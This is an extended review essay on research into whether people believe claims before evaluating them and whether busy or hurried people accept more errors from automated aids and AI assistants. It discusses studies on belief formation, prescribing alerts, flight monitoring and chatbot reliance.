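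Brain imaging can avoid this problem by recording brain activity while someone considers an idea. In *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, researchers used a shell game to lead 70 people to believe, want or merely think something, such as that a dog was hidden in a certain corner. Thinking it without believing it was associated with increased brain activity, as expected if not believing takes an extra step. This is perhaps the best recent evidence for the Spinozan model. But the extra activity could also come from holding an idea in mind while knowing that it may be false, which would take effort on the Cartesian model too.

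Whether people believe a claim before they evaluate it matters most for readers with time to think. If mental load causes acceptance, an undistracted reader can consider a doubtful claim without believing it. But if load only reveals acceptance that was already there, every reader believes the claim at first and has to work to reject it.

### What readers already know

Gilbert used invented words, which are very unlike most of what people read. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used descriptions of people instead. According to Mandelbaum, their participants saw a face with a statement about the person, learned whether it was true or false, and sometimes had to classify a tone as high or low at the same time. Some statements were uninformative when false, such as that a person walks barefoot to work, since almost nobody does. Learning that it is false that a person owns a television is informative,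 because most people own one. Gilbert's asymmetry appeared only for statements that were uninformative when false.

Besides suggesting that surprising facts are easier to remember, Mandelbaum makes a logical objection. People have to consider a statement before they can tell whether it would be informative if false. If they can do that without believing it, they can consider any statement without believing it, and it is hard to explain why they would then accept the uninformative ones after hearing that they are false. This is a good argument against the idea that informativeness decides what people *believe* at first, but a much weaker one against the idea that it decides which labels they *remember*. The critics need only the second idea, which is close to what Nadarevic and Erdfelder later proposed.

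A second experiment by Hasson and colleagues measured reaction times instead of memory. As Peters describes it, people read a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", then quickly decided whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised "optimist" faster when the statement was labelled "true" than when it was unlabelled. If people represent everything they read as true, the unlabelled statement should have helped just as much. On Mandelbaum's view, however, belief comes in degrees, so the label might have strengthened an existing belief.

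Knowledge of the subject makes a clearer difference. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, had 36 psychology students learn 96 claims, with a tone to interrupt them on half of the trials. On the evidence of an earlier group's ratings, some of the claims were ones that almost anybody could judge with confidence ("Soft soap is edible"), and others were ones on which people split evenly ("Toothpaste contains sulphur"). For unfamiliar false claims, interruption lowered the share of correct answers from 55% to 45%. For familiar false claims it fell only from 83% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. True claims were unaffected in both cases. (Answers that came too late counted as wrong, so 45% does not mean that the students did worse than guessing.)

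The students did not need to remember a label to know that soap is inedible, so they could have believed the claim while learning it and corrected themselves during the test. To address this possibility, Richter and colleagues limited the time for each answer to between 1.4 and 2.4 seconds and added claims that the students had not studied. When the claims were about familiar things, shortening the limit harmed answers about studied claims much less than answers about unstudied ones. This suggests that the students had already checked the studied claims when they first read them, even with the tone sounding.

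In two further experiments described by Peters, Richter and colleagues had people read three-word sentences one word at a time and judge the spelling of the last word, without asking them to think about whether the sentence was true. People were slower to confirm a correct spelling, and made more mistakes, when the sentence was false. They had apparently noticed the falsehood without meaning to, and this interfered with answering "yes".

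Participants may still have believed each sentence for a fraction of a second before rejecting it, as the Spinozan model claims. But under that model rejection also takes effort, and it is hard to see why people would make an effort that the task did not require. Even so, readers with solid knowledge can reject a simple falsehood so quickly that any initial belief matters little in practice. Readers without such knowledge are still at risk of believing it, and they also have the most reason to ask somebody else, or an AI assistant, for the answer.

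### The crime reports again

The 1993 sentencing experiment had shown the largest effect of load on a decision. Its closest rerun, *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018), did not reproduce that effect, but its findings were in some ways more worrying. The researchers played two crime reports to 74 students in Brussels. One speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the students knew which was which. The false statements made the crime look worse in one report and excused it in the other. Half of the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*.

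The students judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements were damning, and the effect was about as large with the counting task (0.48 standard deviations) as without it (0.57). The counting was hard enough to make the students worse at remembering statements of every kind. But students in both groups mistook false statements for true ones more often than true ones for false, and the false statements had more influence on the judgements of students who made more of these mistakes.

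A second experiment used text on a screen and a search for the digit 5, much as in 1993. The false statements again influenced everyone, and the distraction made no reliable difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only 43 students remained after exclusions and those with the digit task responded correctly on just 18% of its trials. Many of them may have mostly ignored the digits and read the report, which would have put them under little load. The listening experiment is the better test, since students there detected about 70% of the verbs.

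This result could be read as partial support for the Spinozan view, because it makes the tendency to accept false information look stronger than even Gilbert had claimed. But Pantazi and colleagues conclude that it counts against the Spinozan mechanism. If people believed each statement on hearing it and then used spare attention to reject the false ones, distracting them should have led them to accept more false statements. The researchers suspect that the error happens later, when people remember what a statement said but forget that it was false. People judging the crime might also use a vivid detail without considering whether it was true. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test either mechanism directly.

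The researchers tested two simpler explanations. True statements outnumbered false ones in the original reports, so students might have learned to assume that statements were true. But when the reports contained equal numbers of each, 43 undistracted students were still influenced by the false statements. The last experiment tested whether students simply tend to mistake false statements for true ones. Another 43 students read a short summary of each crime and then the remaining statements one at a time, each with its label printed underneath. Overall, they were no more likely to mistake false statements for true ones than the reverse.

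That last result may be the most useful for understanding ordinary reading. Gilbert's Hopi sentences and most of the later materials were lists of separate statements, whereas people usually encounter false claims in coherent text. A coherent story could make each part seem more plausible, or make it harder to remember which parts to discount. The experiments being compared used different procedures, though, so the story format is a likely but unproven cause.

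### Headlines and repetition

News headlines resemble an AI assistant's claims more closely than the material discussed so far, because they aren't labeled true or false and readers have to judge them from what they know. If mental load or time pressure stopped people from rejecting what they had automatically believed, they should call more headlines true, whether or not the headlines were accurate. Sultan and colleagues imposed a deadline, and Puebla and colleagues had people remember digits, but neither had that effect. The deadline made readers less accurate, but they mistook true headlines for false ones as well as false for true. However, asking people whether a headline is true prompts them to check it, and busy people reading on their own may lack that prompt.

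Repetition can also make people believe a claim, even when they aren't distracted. The illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a familiar claim as truer, persists when people have been warned about it and when they know the correct answer. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study in which repetition raised the ratings even of "The Earth is a perfect square". They think the simplest explanation is that exposure to a claim causes belief in it. The more common explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth, which is often sensible because most of what they hear repeatedly is true. It is also unclear why a second reading would add anything if one were enough for belief, unless belief grows by degrees. The effect implies that high-volume AI use can raise belief by itself, but only if the same claims recur, as when an agent states a wrong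 assumption in its plan, a code comment and its final summary, and its supervisor reads all three.

### What remains of the claim

The evidence no longer supports the general claim that people believe whatever they understand until they make the effort to reject it. It still supports a narrower claim about people who know little about a subject and have no particular reason to expect falsehoods. If distraction keeps them from registering or remembering that a statement is false, they tend to treat it as true when they have to answer anyway. Whether they believe the statement before they answer is an open question.

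A confident answer from an AI assistant on an unfamiliar subject meets those conditions rather well. A developer handling three agents at once might read that a library closes its database connections automatically, when in fact it doesn't. The experiments on background knowledge suggest that she will probably notice the error, even while busy, if she has used the library for years and knows how it behaves. If she has never used it, nothing in the sentence will alert her to the error, because the claim is plausible and fits the paragraph around it.

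On the informed Cartesian account, what she does next should depend on her options and her expectations. She may well leave the question open if she can. But writing the code forces a choice, and a request for approval often has only two buttons, with no "unsure" option. The bias that disappeared in the laboratory could therefore return when she uses the assistant. If the assistant has been right all morning, she has good reason to guess that it is right again, though an obvious recent mistake should make her more likely to guess that it is wrong.

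If the results from Brussels carry over to AI assistants, reading without distraction would not fully protect a user. The students there had nothing else to do and knew which voice was unreliable, but it still influenced their judgement of the crime. A long, well-written explanation from an assistant has much the same form as the crime reports in that study, with a few false details in a mostly true story. However, none of these experiments used AI text, and most participants were students with nothing at stake, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in real work.

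## Do busy people miss more errors made by automated aids?

Busy people miss more failures when part of their job is to watch over an automated system, such as a program that monitors an aircraft's instruments. There is much weaker evidence that being busy makes people miss more errors from aids that advise on a particular decision, such as whether a prescription is safe. People miss many of those errors even when they have nothing else to do, and an experiment that interrupted them or gave them longer cases found no clear increase. An AI assistant's written answers are more like advice on a prescription than like a program that monitors instruments.

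### Monitoring while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

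The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed high or stayed low throughout the experiment, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it switched. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

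This is some of the clearest evidence that having other work to do makes people miss an automated system's errors. People saw the failures when they had nothing else to do, so the failures can't have been hard to see. The constant routine also wasn't enough to cause the problem without the other tasks.

The study compared automated routines of constant reliability with ones whose reliability changed. Some of the constant routines were poor, so the result does not show that people stopped checking because the automation was so good. Perhaps they got into the habit of looking rarely, and only a change in the routine's behaviour disrupted it.

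The routine in that experiment failed repeatedly, unlike most real automation. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made it fail only once in a session. People who also had manual tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored the same display, and a failure late in the session was easier to miss than an early one. A single failure is closer to what someone faces when their AI assistant has been right all morning, although one failure per person gives only a coarse measure of how well each person was monitoring.

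### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such results to manual tasks competing with the automated one for attention. The flight simulation shows why the automated task would usually get less of it. People who neglect the tracking task see the error grow within seconds, but neglecting the gauges has no consequences while the automated routine is working. The longer it works, the more reason people have to check the gauges less often.

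This account fits the main features of the 1993 results. People monitored well when they had no manual tasks competing for their attention. The problem took about 20 minutes to appear, as we would expect if people need some experience of a system before they start to neglect it. The account may also explain why practice doesn't cure complacency, since people who practice with an aid that seldom fails mostly get used to not needing to check it.

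The experiments show only that people with other tasks missed failures they could otherwise have caught. They don't establish how often an operator should check an automated aid, and checking less often can be sensible when the aid rarely fails.

None of this depends on the Spinozan model. When the routine misses a malfunction, it reports nothing, so the operator has no statement to understand and believe. An operator who also misses the malfunction most likely didn't look at the display or looked without paying attention. Mental load can therefore make people miss an automated aid's errors without changing how they form beliefs.

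### Errors without a second task

Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, came to think that automation bias occurred only when people had several tasks at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) checked this view against the published experiments. They found 890 papers from 1983 to 2015 and kept 40, only six of them from healthcare. They included only experiments in which people made errors while using automation they could have checked, on tasks they could have done themselves.

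Lyell and Coiera rated each task for verification complexity, or how hard it is to work out whether the automation is right. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a display, and when verification complexity was high.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that shows what makes a check complex. In both versions of the task, people had to notice when a reading left its normal range. In the easier version, the dials had danger zones marked on them, so people could check each one at a glance. In the harder version, they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading, and they monitored less well.

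Verification complexity might explain both the flight results and the errors in single tasks. According to Lyell and colleagues, it seems to add up across simultaneous tasks. If so, monitoring several simple gauges while steering could be as demanding as checking one difficult diagnosis, and people would check less thoroughly in both cases.

The evidence for this idea is fairly thin, though. Lyell and Coiera compared experiments that differed in many ways besides how hard it was to check the automation. They warn that studies report automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was statistically significant compared with a condition without automation. A better test would keep the task the same and change only how hard the automation is to check.

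### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell and colleagues then ran an experiment that did include a condition without automation. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine possible errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

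The system showed correct alerts for three of the patients and no alerts for another three. For the last three, it did not warn about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always double-check the alerts in a drug reference built into the system.

One scenario in each set of three was complex, with eight medicines and nine other facts about the patient, such as allergies and test results. The other two were simple, with three medicines and three other facts. In one of the simple scenarios, the system interrupted students while they were looking at drug information. They had to find three pieces of information, keep them in mind and calculate a dose before they could continue.

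| Scenario | Prescribed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts | Withheld a safe medicine: no alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 8% | 79% | 3% | 69% |
| Simple, interrupted | 55% | 8% | 79% | 6% | 59% |
| Complex | 48% | 9% | 75% | 13% | 64% |

Across all three kinds of scenario, faulty alerts raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous medicine from 49% to 78%, and the share who withheld the safe one from 7% to 64%. Students with faulty alerts were nearly three times as likely to withhold the safe medicine as the dangerous one (64% versus 22%).

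But correct alerts cut the share who prescribed the dangerous medicine to 8%, so the students had good reason to pay attention to the system. If these rates stayed the same whatever the system's accuracy, it would only have to be correct in a little over two-fifths of cases for students to miss fewer dangerous medicines with it than without it. (This leaves out the harm from withholding safe medicines.)

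When the alerts were faulty, interruptions made almost no difference to how many students missed the dangerous medicine. Interrupted students were less likely to obey a false alarm, 59% against 69%, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Complexity had no reliable effect on either error with faulty alerts. Lyell and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Goddard and colleagues with general practitioners, which had a partly similar result. Difficult cases made the doctors less accurate when they worked unaided, but did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

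I would not conclude from this that interruptions are harmless. The researchers planned the experiment to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more between faulty alerts and no alerts, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of interruptions. The interruption also came only after a student had begun looking at drug information, so the experiment could not show whether interruptions stop people from starting to check, which seems the greater danger on a busy ward.

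The interruption was mild in other ways too. Students had plenty of time to remember what they had been doing, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. Lyell and colleagues say that more demanding competing tasks might have produced a different result.

The researchers suspect that the simple and complex scenarios were too similar in difficulty to test the effect of complexity, because students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine about as often in both. The experiment is much better evidence that automation bias can be severe without distraction than that distraction doesn't matter.

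### Looking without seeing

The prescribing system also logged which pages of the drug reference each student opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed this log for the scenarios without interruptions.

Students opened at least one reference page in 65% of scenarios, but 11 of the 120 never opened any. Significantly fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the alerts were faulty than when there were no alerts. When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones.

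Students who did not open the relevant page generally made more errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that checking less caused the errors. That is plausible, since the page contained the answer, but the students chose whether to look, so those who did may have been more careful in general or have known enough pharmacology to be suspicious.

Students often made the wrong decision even after opening the page with the correct information. With no alerts, 35% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the page that warned against it, and 46% did so with faulty alerts. When students looked up a medicine after a false alarm, 46% still withheld it, although the page contradicted the alarm and the researchers had told them to trust the page over the alerts.

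Researchers have reported the same thing in aviation and process control, and call it "looking but not seeing". Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who rely on an aid process the information they look up with less mental effort, even when they have all of it. This extends the attention explanation to people with only one task, whose attention can lapse even when nothing else competes for it.

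This also complicates the definition of uncritical acceptance as acceptance without a worthwhile check. A student who opens the right page but skims past the warning has checked, though not carefully enough to catch the error. Time spent reading is only a slightly better measure than whether the student opened the page. Students who missed the dangerous medicine spent 25% of their time on the reference, while those who caught it spent 28%.

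The log also gives a hint about volume. In simple scenarios students spent 34% of their time on the reference, but in complex scenarios they spent only 20%. The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds if it was simple and 5 minutes 25 seconds if it was complex, so students read the reference for very roughly one minute in both cases. That comes to about 18 seconds per medicine when there were three to prescribe and 8 seconds when there were eight. (The percentages and the times come from somewhat different sets of scenarios, so this is only a rough estimate.)

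Even so, students did not miss the dangerous medicine more often in the complex scenarios. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera find this puzzling and suggest that both kinds of scenario may already have been complex enough to produce automation bias. Another possibility is that the students saved time mostly on medicines that looked harmless, since they were about as likely to open the page for the dangerous medicine in both kinds of scenario. People who review a lot of AI output might do the same, but only if they know enough to tell which items look suspicious.

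### Does mental load cause the errors?

In an analysis published in 2018, the same three researchers compared the mental load of students who made errors with that of students who did not. According to the 2019 paper, students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced significantly *lower* load than students who caught it, and students who obeyed false alarms did not differ in load from those who ignored them. If overload caused automation bias, the students who made errors should have been under more load.

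This result counts against the view that errors come from mental overload, but it doesn't show that busy people make fewer errors. The researchers think the students who missed the dangerous medicine put less effort into the task. Somebody who leaves the checking to the alerts has less to think about. Noticing a possible drug interaction could also have added to students' mental load, because they then had to work out whether it was real and what to do about it.

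In the flight simulation, the researchers gave people extra work and could observe how it affected their monitoring. But the prescribing students did not face the deadlines or competing demands they would have in a hospital.

The two findings are therefore compatible. A person flying the simulator may be working hard overall while putting almost no effort into the gauges, and a student with nothing else to do may still put little effort into a prescription. Both miss the error because they give it too little attention. To find out how many more errors people miss when they are busy, researchers could give the prescribing students a demanding second task throughout and log what they look up, but none of these experiments did that.

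Lyell and Coiera suggested in their review that lightening people's mental load might reduce automation bias. That makes sense for people with too many tasks, who could use the freed attention for monitoring. But the students who missed the dangerous medicine seem to have had spare attention they didn't use, so a lighter workload might not have helped them.

Reviews have generally treated workload as a cause. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that Goddard and colleagues thought, in an earlier review, that workload, complex tasks and time pressure all made people rely more on automation. Romeo and Conti also describe overload as the most significant factor that keeps people from checking automation properly. They take this from Lyell and Coiera, so it isn't independent evidence, and they word it more strongly than Lyell and Coiera, who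 concluded that automation bias "appears to be associated" with mental load.

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They argue that trust and limited attention do not fully explain automation bias, which also depends on how hard the advice is to check, people's expertise, their understanding of AI and the complexity of the AI's explanations. They conclude that people who put more effort into checking recommendations are less complacent about wrong ones.

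Their review is a limited guide to the effect of workload. It leaves out conference papers and preprints, where much research on AI assistance appears. It also uses "automation bias" and "automation complacency" interchangeably, which is a drawback here because the best evidence that distraction does harm comes from experiments on monitoring and may not apply to people weighing advice.

### From gauges to written claims

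A written claim from an AI assistant is usually harder to check than a gauge, because nothing on the screen marks it as out of range. If Lyell and Coiera are right about verification complexity, readers may accept a false claim even when they give it their full attention. So although people in the flight simulator monitored almost perfectly when they had no other tasks, their performance is a poor guide to how well an undistracted reader would do.

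The omission errors carry over more directly to AI assistants. A developer whose code-review assistant comments only on style could easily assume from the lack of other warnings that the code is safe, much as the students did when no alert appeared. She hasn't accepted a false claim, because the assistant never said the code was safe, so an experiment that only asked her to judge the assistant's statements would not detect the error.

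The false alarms are closer to an assistant's claims, since each was a short written statement that something was wrong with a prescription. But the experiment measured whether students obeyed the alerts, not whether they believed them. A student might have withheld the medicine as a precaution even if she thought the alert was probably mistaken. With an AI assistant, ignoring a doubtful answer may well be the cautious choice. The 64% of students who obeyed false alarms is therefore not an estimate of how many people would believe a chatbot.

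The faulty alerts were also far more common than most errors are in practice. They appeared in half of the scenarios that had alerts, and students still followed them. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to make automation bias worse, so people may be even less likely to catch a mistake by an assistant that is nearly always right, though there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

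An assistant's reliability also varies, and it may be excellent on one subject and poor on the next. Varying reliability helped people in the flight simulator stay alert, but anybody who looked could easily see a malfunction there and learn when the routine was doing badly. A wrong answer from an assistant can read just as well as a right one, and users who never discover the errors have no reason to become more careful.

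Unlike gauges, assistants can also explain their answers. An explanation might make a claim easier to check, for example by pointing to the relevant line of the documentation. But Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions, and that both very technical and very simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A distracted reader may find an explanation reassuring without following it, much as some of the students opened the right page but missed the warning on it.

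## Do time pressure and mental load make people accept more wrong answers from AI assistants?

People who consult an AI assistant usually accept its answer, even when the answer is wrong and they have plenty of time to think. In the most direct test so far, a 30-second limit did not reliably change how often people followed wrong answers, though it made them worse at finding the right answer themselves. Other studies have found that people rely more on AI under load, but the load came from hard decisions or from a second task people did while using a different kind of AI. Paying people and telling them when they were wrong had a clearer effect than hurrying them, so people seem to accept wrong answers partly because they don't try to check them.

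### Wrong answers without added load

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. About a third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People with access to the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

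People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both chatbot figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

The 79.8% figure overstates the damage, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. If those who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as people working alone, and the chatbot had no effect on those who left it closed, then consulting a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy from about 46% to 19%. On that estimate, only about a third of the wrong answers people followed replaced a right one. The true share may be lower, since people who ask for help probably find the puzzles harder than average.

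The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. This suggests that the users believed many of the answers rather than just typing them in, but they gave only one rating for the whole test, so we can't tell from it which answers they believed.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Following a wrong answer doesn't by itself show a lack of scrutiny, just as it didn't for the radiologists who rated mammograms. But these puzzles need only a little arithmetic, so most people could have usefully checked the answer.

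Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether people with an assistant still admit that they don't know something. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose these details because the model in the experiment, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. (Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly when the researchers tried them.)

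In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, people without the assistant declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time when no money was at stake, and people with it declined between 1% and 6% of the time. The largest drop was in an experiment with 310 people, where those without the assistant declined 44% of the time and those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. It made little difference whether people had to request the assistant's answer or it appeared automatically.

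In the three experiments that scored accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without the assistant answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with it answered only 9.2% correctly. Some of those with the assistant must have given up a correct answer that they knew or would have guessed. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the assistant.

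These results make an "unsure" option look less useful than it did in Street and Kingstone's experiment, where distracted people stopped favouring "truth" once they could say they were unsure. The people answering film questions could decline throughout, but almost never did once an answer was available. However, Street and Kingstone's students had only a faded memory to go on, whereas the assistant supplied a specific, plausible-sounding answer. It is also unknown whether people decline just as rarely when an assistant is usually right, although they would then have much better reason to accept its answers.

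### A 30-second limit

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of a deadline. All 485 participants could consult the chatbot, except on one randomly chosen puzzle. Of these participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 had no time limit. Shaw and Nave expected the deadline to increase reliance on the chatbot, because people in a hurry have less time to notice a mistake and reconsider.

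| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

People under the deadline opened the chat slightly less often. They followed slightly fewer wrong answers and far fewer right ones, and ended up following wrong answers a little more often than right ones, as if they could no longer tell them apart. But the deadline's effect on following right answers did not differ reliably from its effect on following wrong ones (p = 0.102). The estimate is imprecise, so a substantial loss of discernment is still possible.

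The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong. People had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, question the chatbot, read its reply and type an answer. Some presumably ran out of time before entering an answer they had already chosen.

Unfinished puzzles could also hide an increase in acceptance if they count as puzzles on which people did not follow the chatbot, because someone may believe its wrong answer but run out of time before typing it. For example, if the timer cut off one in ten of the puzzles on which people consulted a wrong chatbot, the 72.3% would correspond to about 80% of the puzzles they finished, compared with 74.6% without a limit. A better design would record what people were about to answer when the time ran out, or report unfinished puzzles separately.

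### Did time pressure amplify surrender?

The follow rates in Study 2 do not show that time pressure amplified cognitive surrender, though some accounts of this research say it did. That claim probably comes from another analysis in the paper, which combined all three of Shaw and Nave's studies and included only the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In those cases, people could follow the wrong answer, reject it and find the right one, or reject it and still get the puzzle wrong.

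Under time pressure, the share of cases in which people rejected a chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share in which they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about eight points, while the share in which they followed the chatbot rose by only about four, to 80%.

Shaw and Nave then compared people who followed the wrong answer only with those who found the right one. In this comparison, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044), though the confidence interval ran from almost no effect to nearly a tenfold increase. Most of the increase came from fewer people successfully correcting the wrong answer. The comparison also left out people who rejected the wrong answer but couldn't solve the puzzle in time, even though they hadn't surrendered.

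The 80% here and the 72.3% in Study 2 describe the same group of people, so the two analyses must have treated some answers differently, perhaps the unfinished ones. The claim that time pressure amplified the pattern doesn't seem to come from an earlier set of results. The abstract of the first posted version of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* already had the same wording as the later one, that time pressure "did not eliminate" the pattern, which is a much weaker claim.

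Shaw and Nave also argue that a correct chatbot protects people from the effects of a deadline, but it raised accuracy without reducing the deadline's effect. In the combined analysis of all participants, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both with a correct chatbot and without one. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right, while people who used it once or never solved 34.0% of all their puzzles. However, people chose how much to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A person in a hurry is still much better off with a correct assistant than without one, which counts in favour of accepting answers quickly if the assistant is usually right.

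Time pressure also had mixed effects on pathology experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 of them estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Under a time limit, they gave more weight to the AI's estimate but were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. They made this switch in about 7% of the estimates they made with AI, and the resulting errors were larger under time pressure.

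These findings are compatible because the researchers counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. A bad AI estimate could move a pathologist from 60% to 40% without causing an error by this standard, so counting only errors may miss a modest increase in reliance. Earlier research on automated aids is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less.

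### When the decision itself is hard

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, found a much larger effect of mental load, but the load came from the decision itself. They showed 34 people noisy pictures of things such as boats, dogs and chairs. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four labels, then saw the AI's choice, which was right 80% of the time, and answered again.

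The researchers used scalp electrodes to estimate how hard each person was working during the first answer. They divided the strength of theta waves at the front of the head by the strength of alpha waves further back, a ratio that tends to rise with mental effort. An algorithm then sorted each person's pictures into high and low load. For pictures the researchers had already classed as easy or hard, its results matched theirs 79% of the time.

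When the AI was wrong, the odds that people correctly kept their own answer were about a tenth as high under high load as under low load. Load didn't make them reliably better or worse at adopting the AI's right answers. On low-load pictures, people with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On high-load pictures, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's answers. Heat maps showing which parts of the picture had influenced the AI made no detectable difference.

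Part of this effect may come from how Zhang and colleagues scored reliance. They counted any switch to the AI's wrong answer as overreliance, even if the person's first answer was also wrong, but gave credit for keeping a first answer only if it was right. People give more wrong first answers on hard pictures, so the score falls even if they switch as often as they do on easy ones.

For example, suppose that the AI is wrong on 100 pictures, people's first answers always differ from the AI's, and they switch to its answer 30% of the time. If 90 of their first answers are right, they correctly keep 63 and overrely on 30. If only 40 are right, they correctly keep 28 and still overrely on 30. The odds of correctly keeping an answer rather than overrelying fall by more than half, although people switch equally often. Zhang and colleagues observed a much steeper fall, so the scoring probably doesn't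 explain all of it.

The more important limitation is that people were not distracted. Much of their overreliance was also not uncritical acceptance because, as with the fabricated hotel reviews, they often had no good way to check. Mental effort may not have caused the overreliance either. Hard pictures make people work harder and make errors difficult to spot, so effort and overreliance would rise together anyway.

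### When there is something else to do

In the study closest to everyday distraction, *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), 30 people carried out several drone-control tasks at once in a simulator. An AI raised alerts for one of the tasks and could show basic information about what it had detected. Everyone worked under low, medium and high workload, and the AI-supported task was sometimes high priority and sometimes low.

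Higher workload made people worse at the AI-supported task and more reliant on the AI, especially when that task was a low priority. They also checked fewer of its alerts, although many were false. How often they looked at the AI's explanations depended on the task's priority but not on workload.

This is good evidence that being busy can reduce checking, because the researchers set the workload themselves. It fits the idea that manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, as in the older flight simulations. But checking less was not necessarily a mistake. Alami and colleagues describe some of the extra reliance as "proper offloading", since it freed people to do other work. If responding to a false alert means only a short detour, it may be reasonable to respond without checking when something more important needs attention.

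Training may help. In a 2024 dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, Alami reports that training reduced blind reliance on the AI's recommendations, and that practice with real-time explanations could work as well as guided instruction. In older automation research, by contrast, training did not prevent automation bias.

However, an alert about a drone differs from a paragraph from a chatbot because it concerns a single event, and the operator can usually look at the screen to see whether it is real. Experiments that give people a second task while they use a language model are hard to find, and Shaw and Nave mention other forms of cognitive load as a subject for future research.

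In the master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) measured workload in people using a language model but did not vary it. In the first of two studies, 36 people completed practical tasks using an augmented-reality display, half of them with the model's help. People who reported a higher workload tended to trust AI less, especially in the group with the model's help. We might expect the opposite if busy people were more credulous, but confusing instructions could easily have both increased workload and reduced trust.

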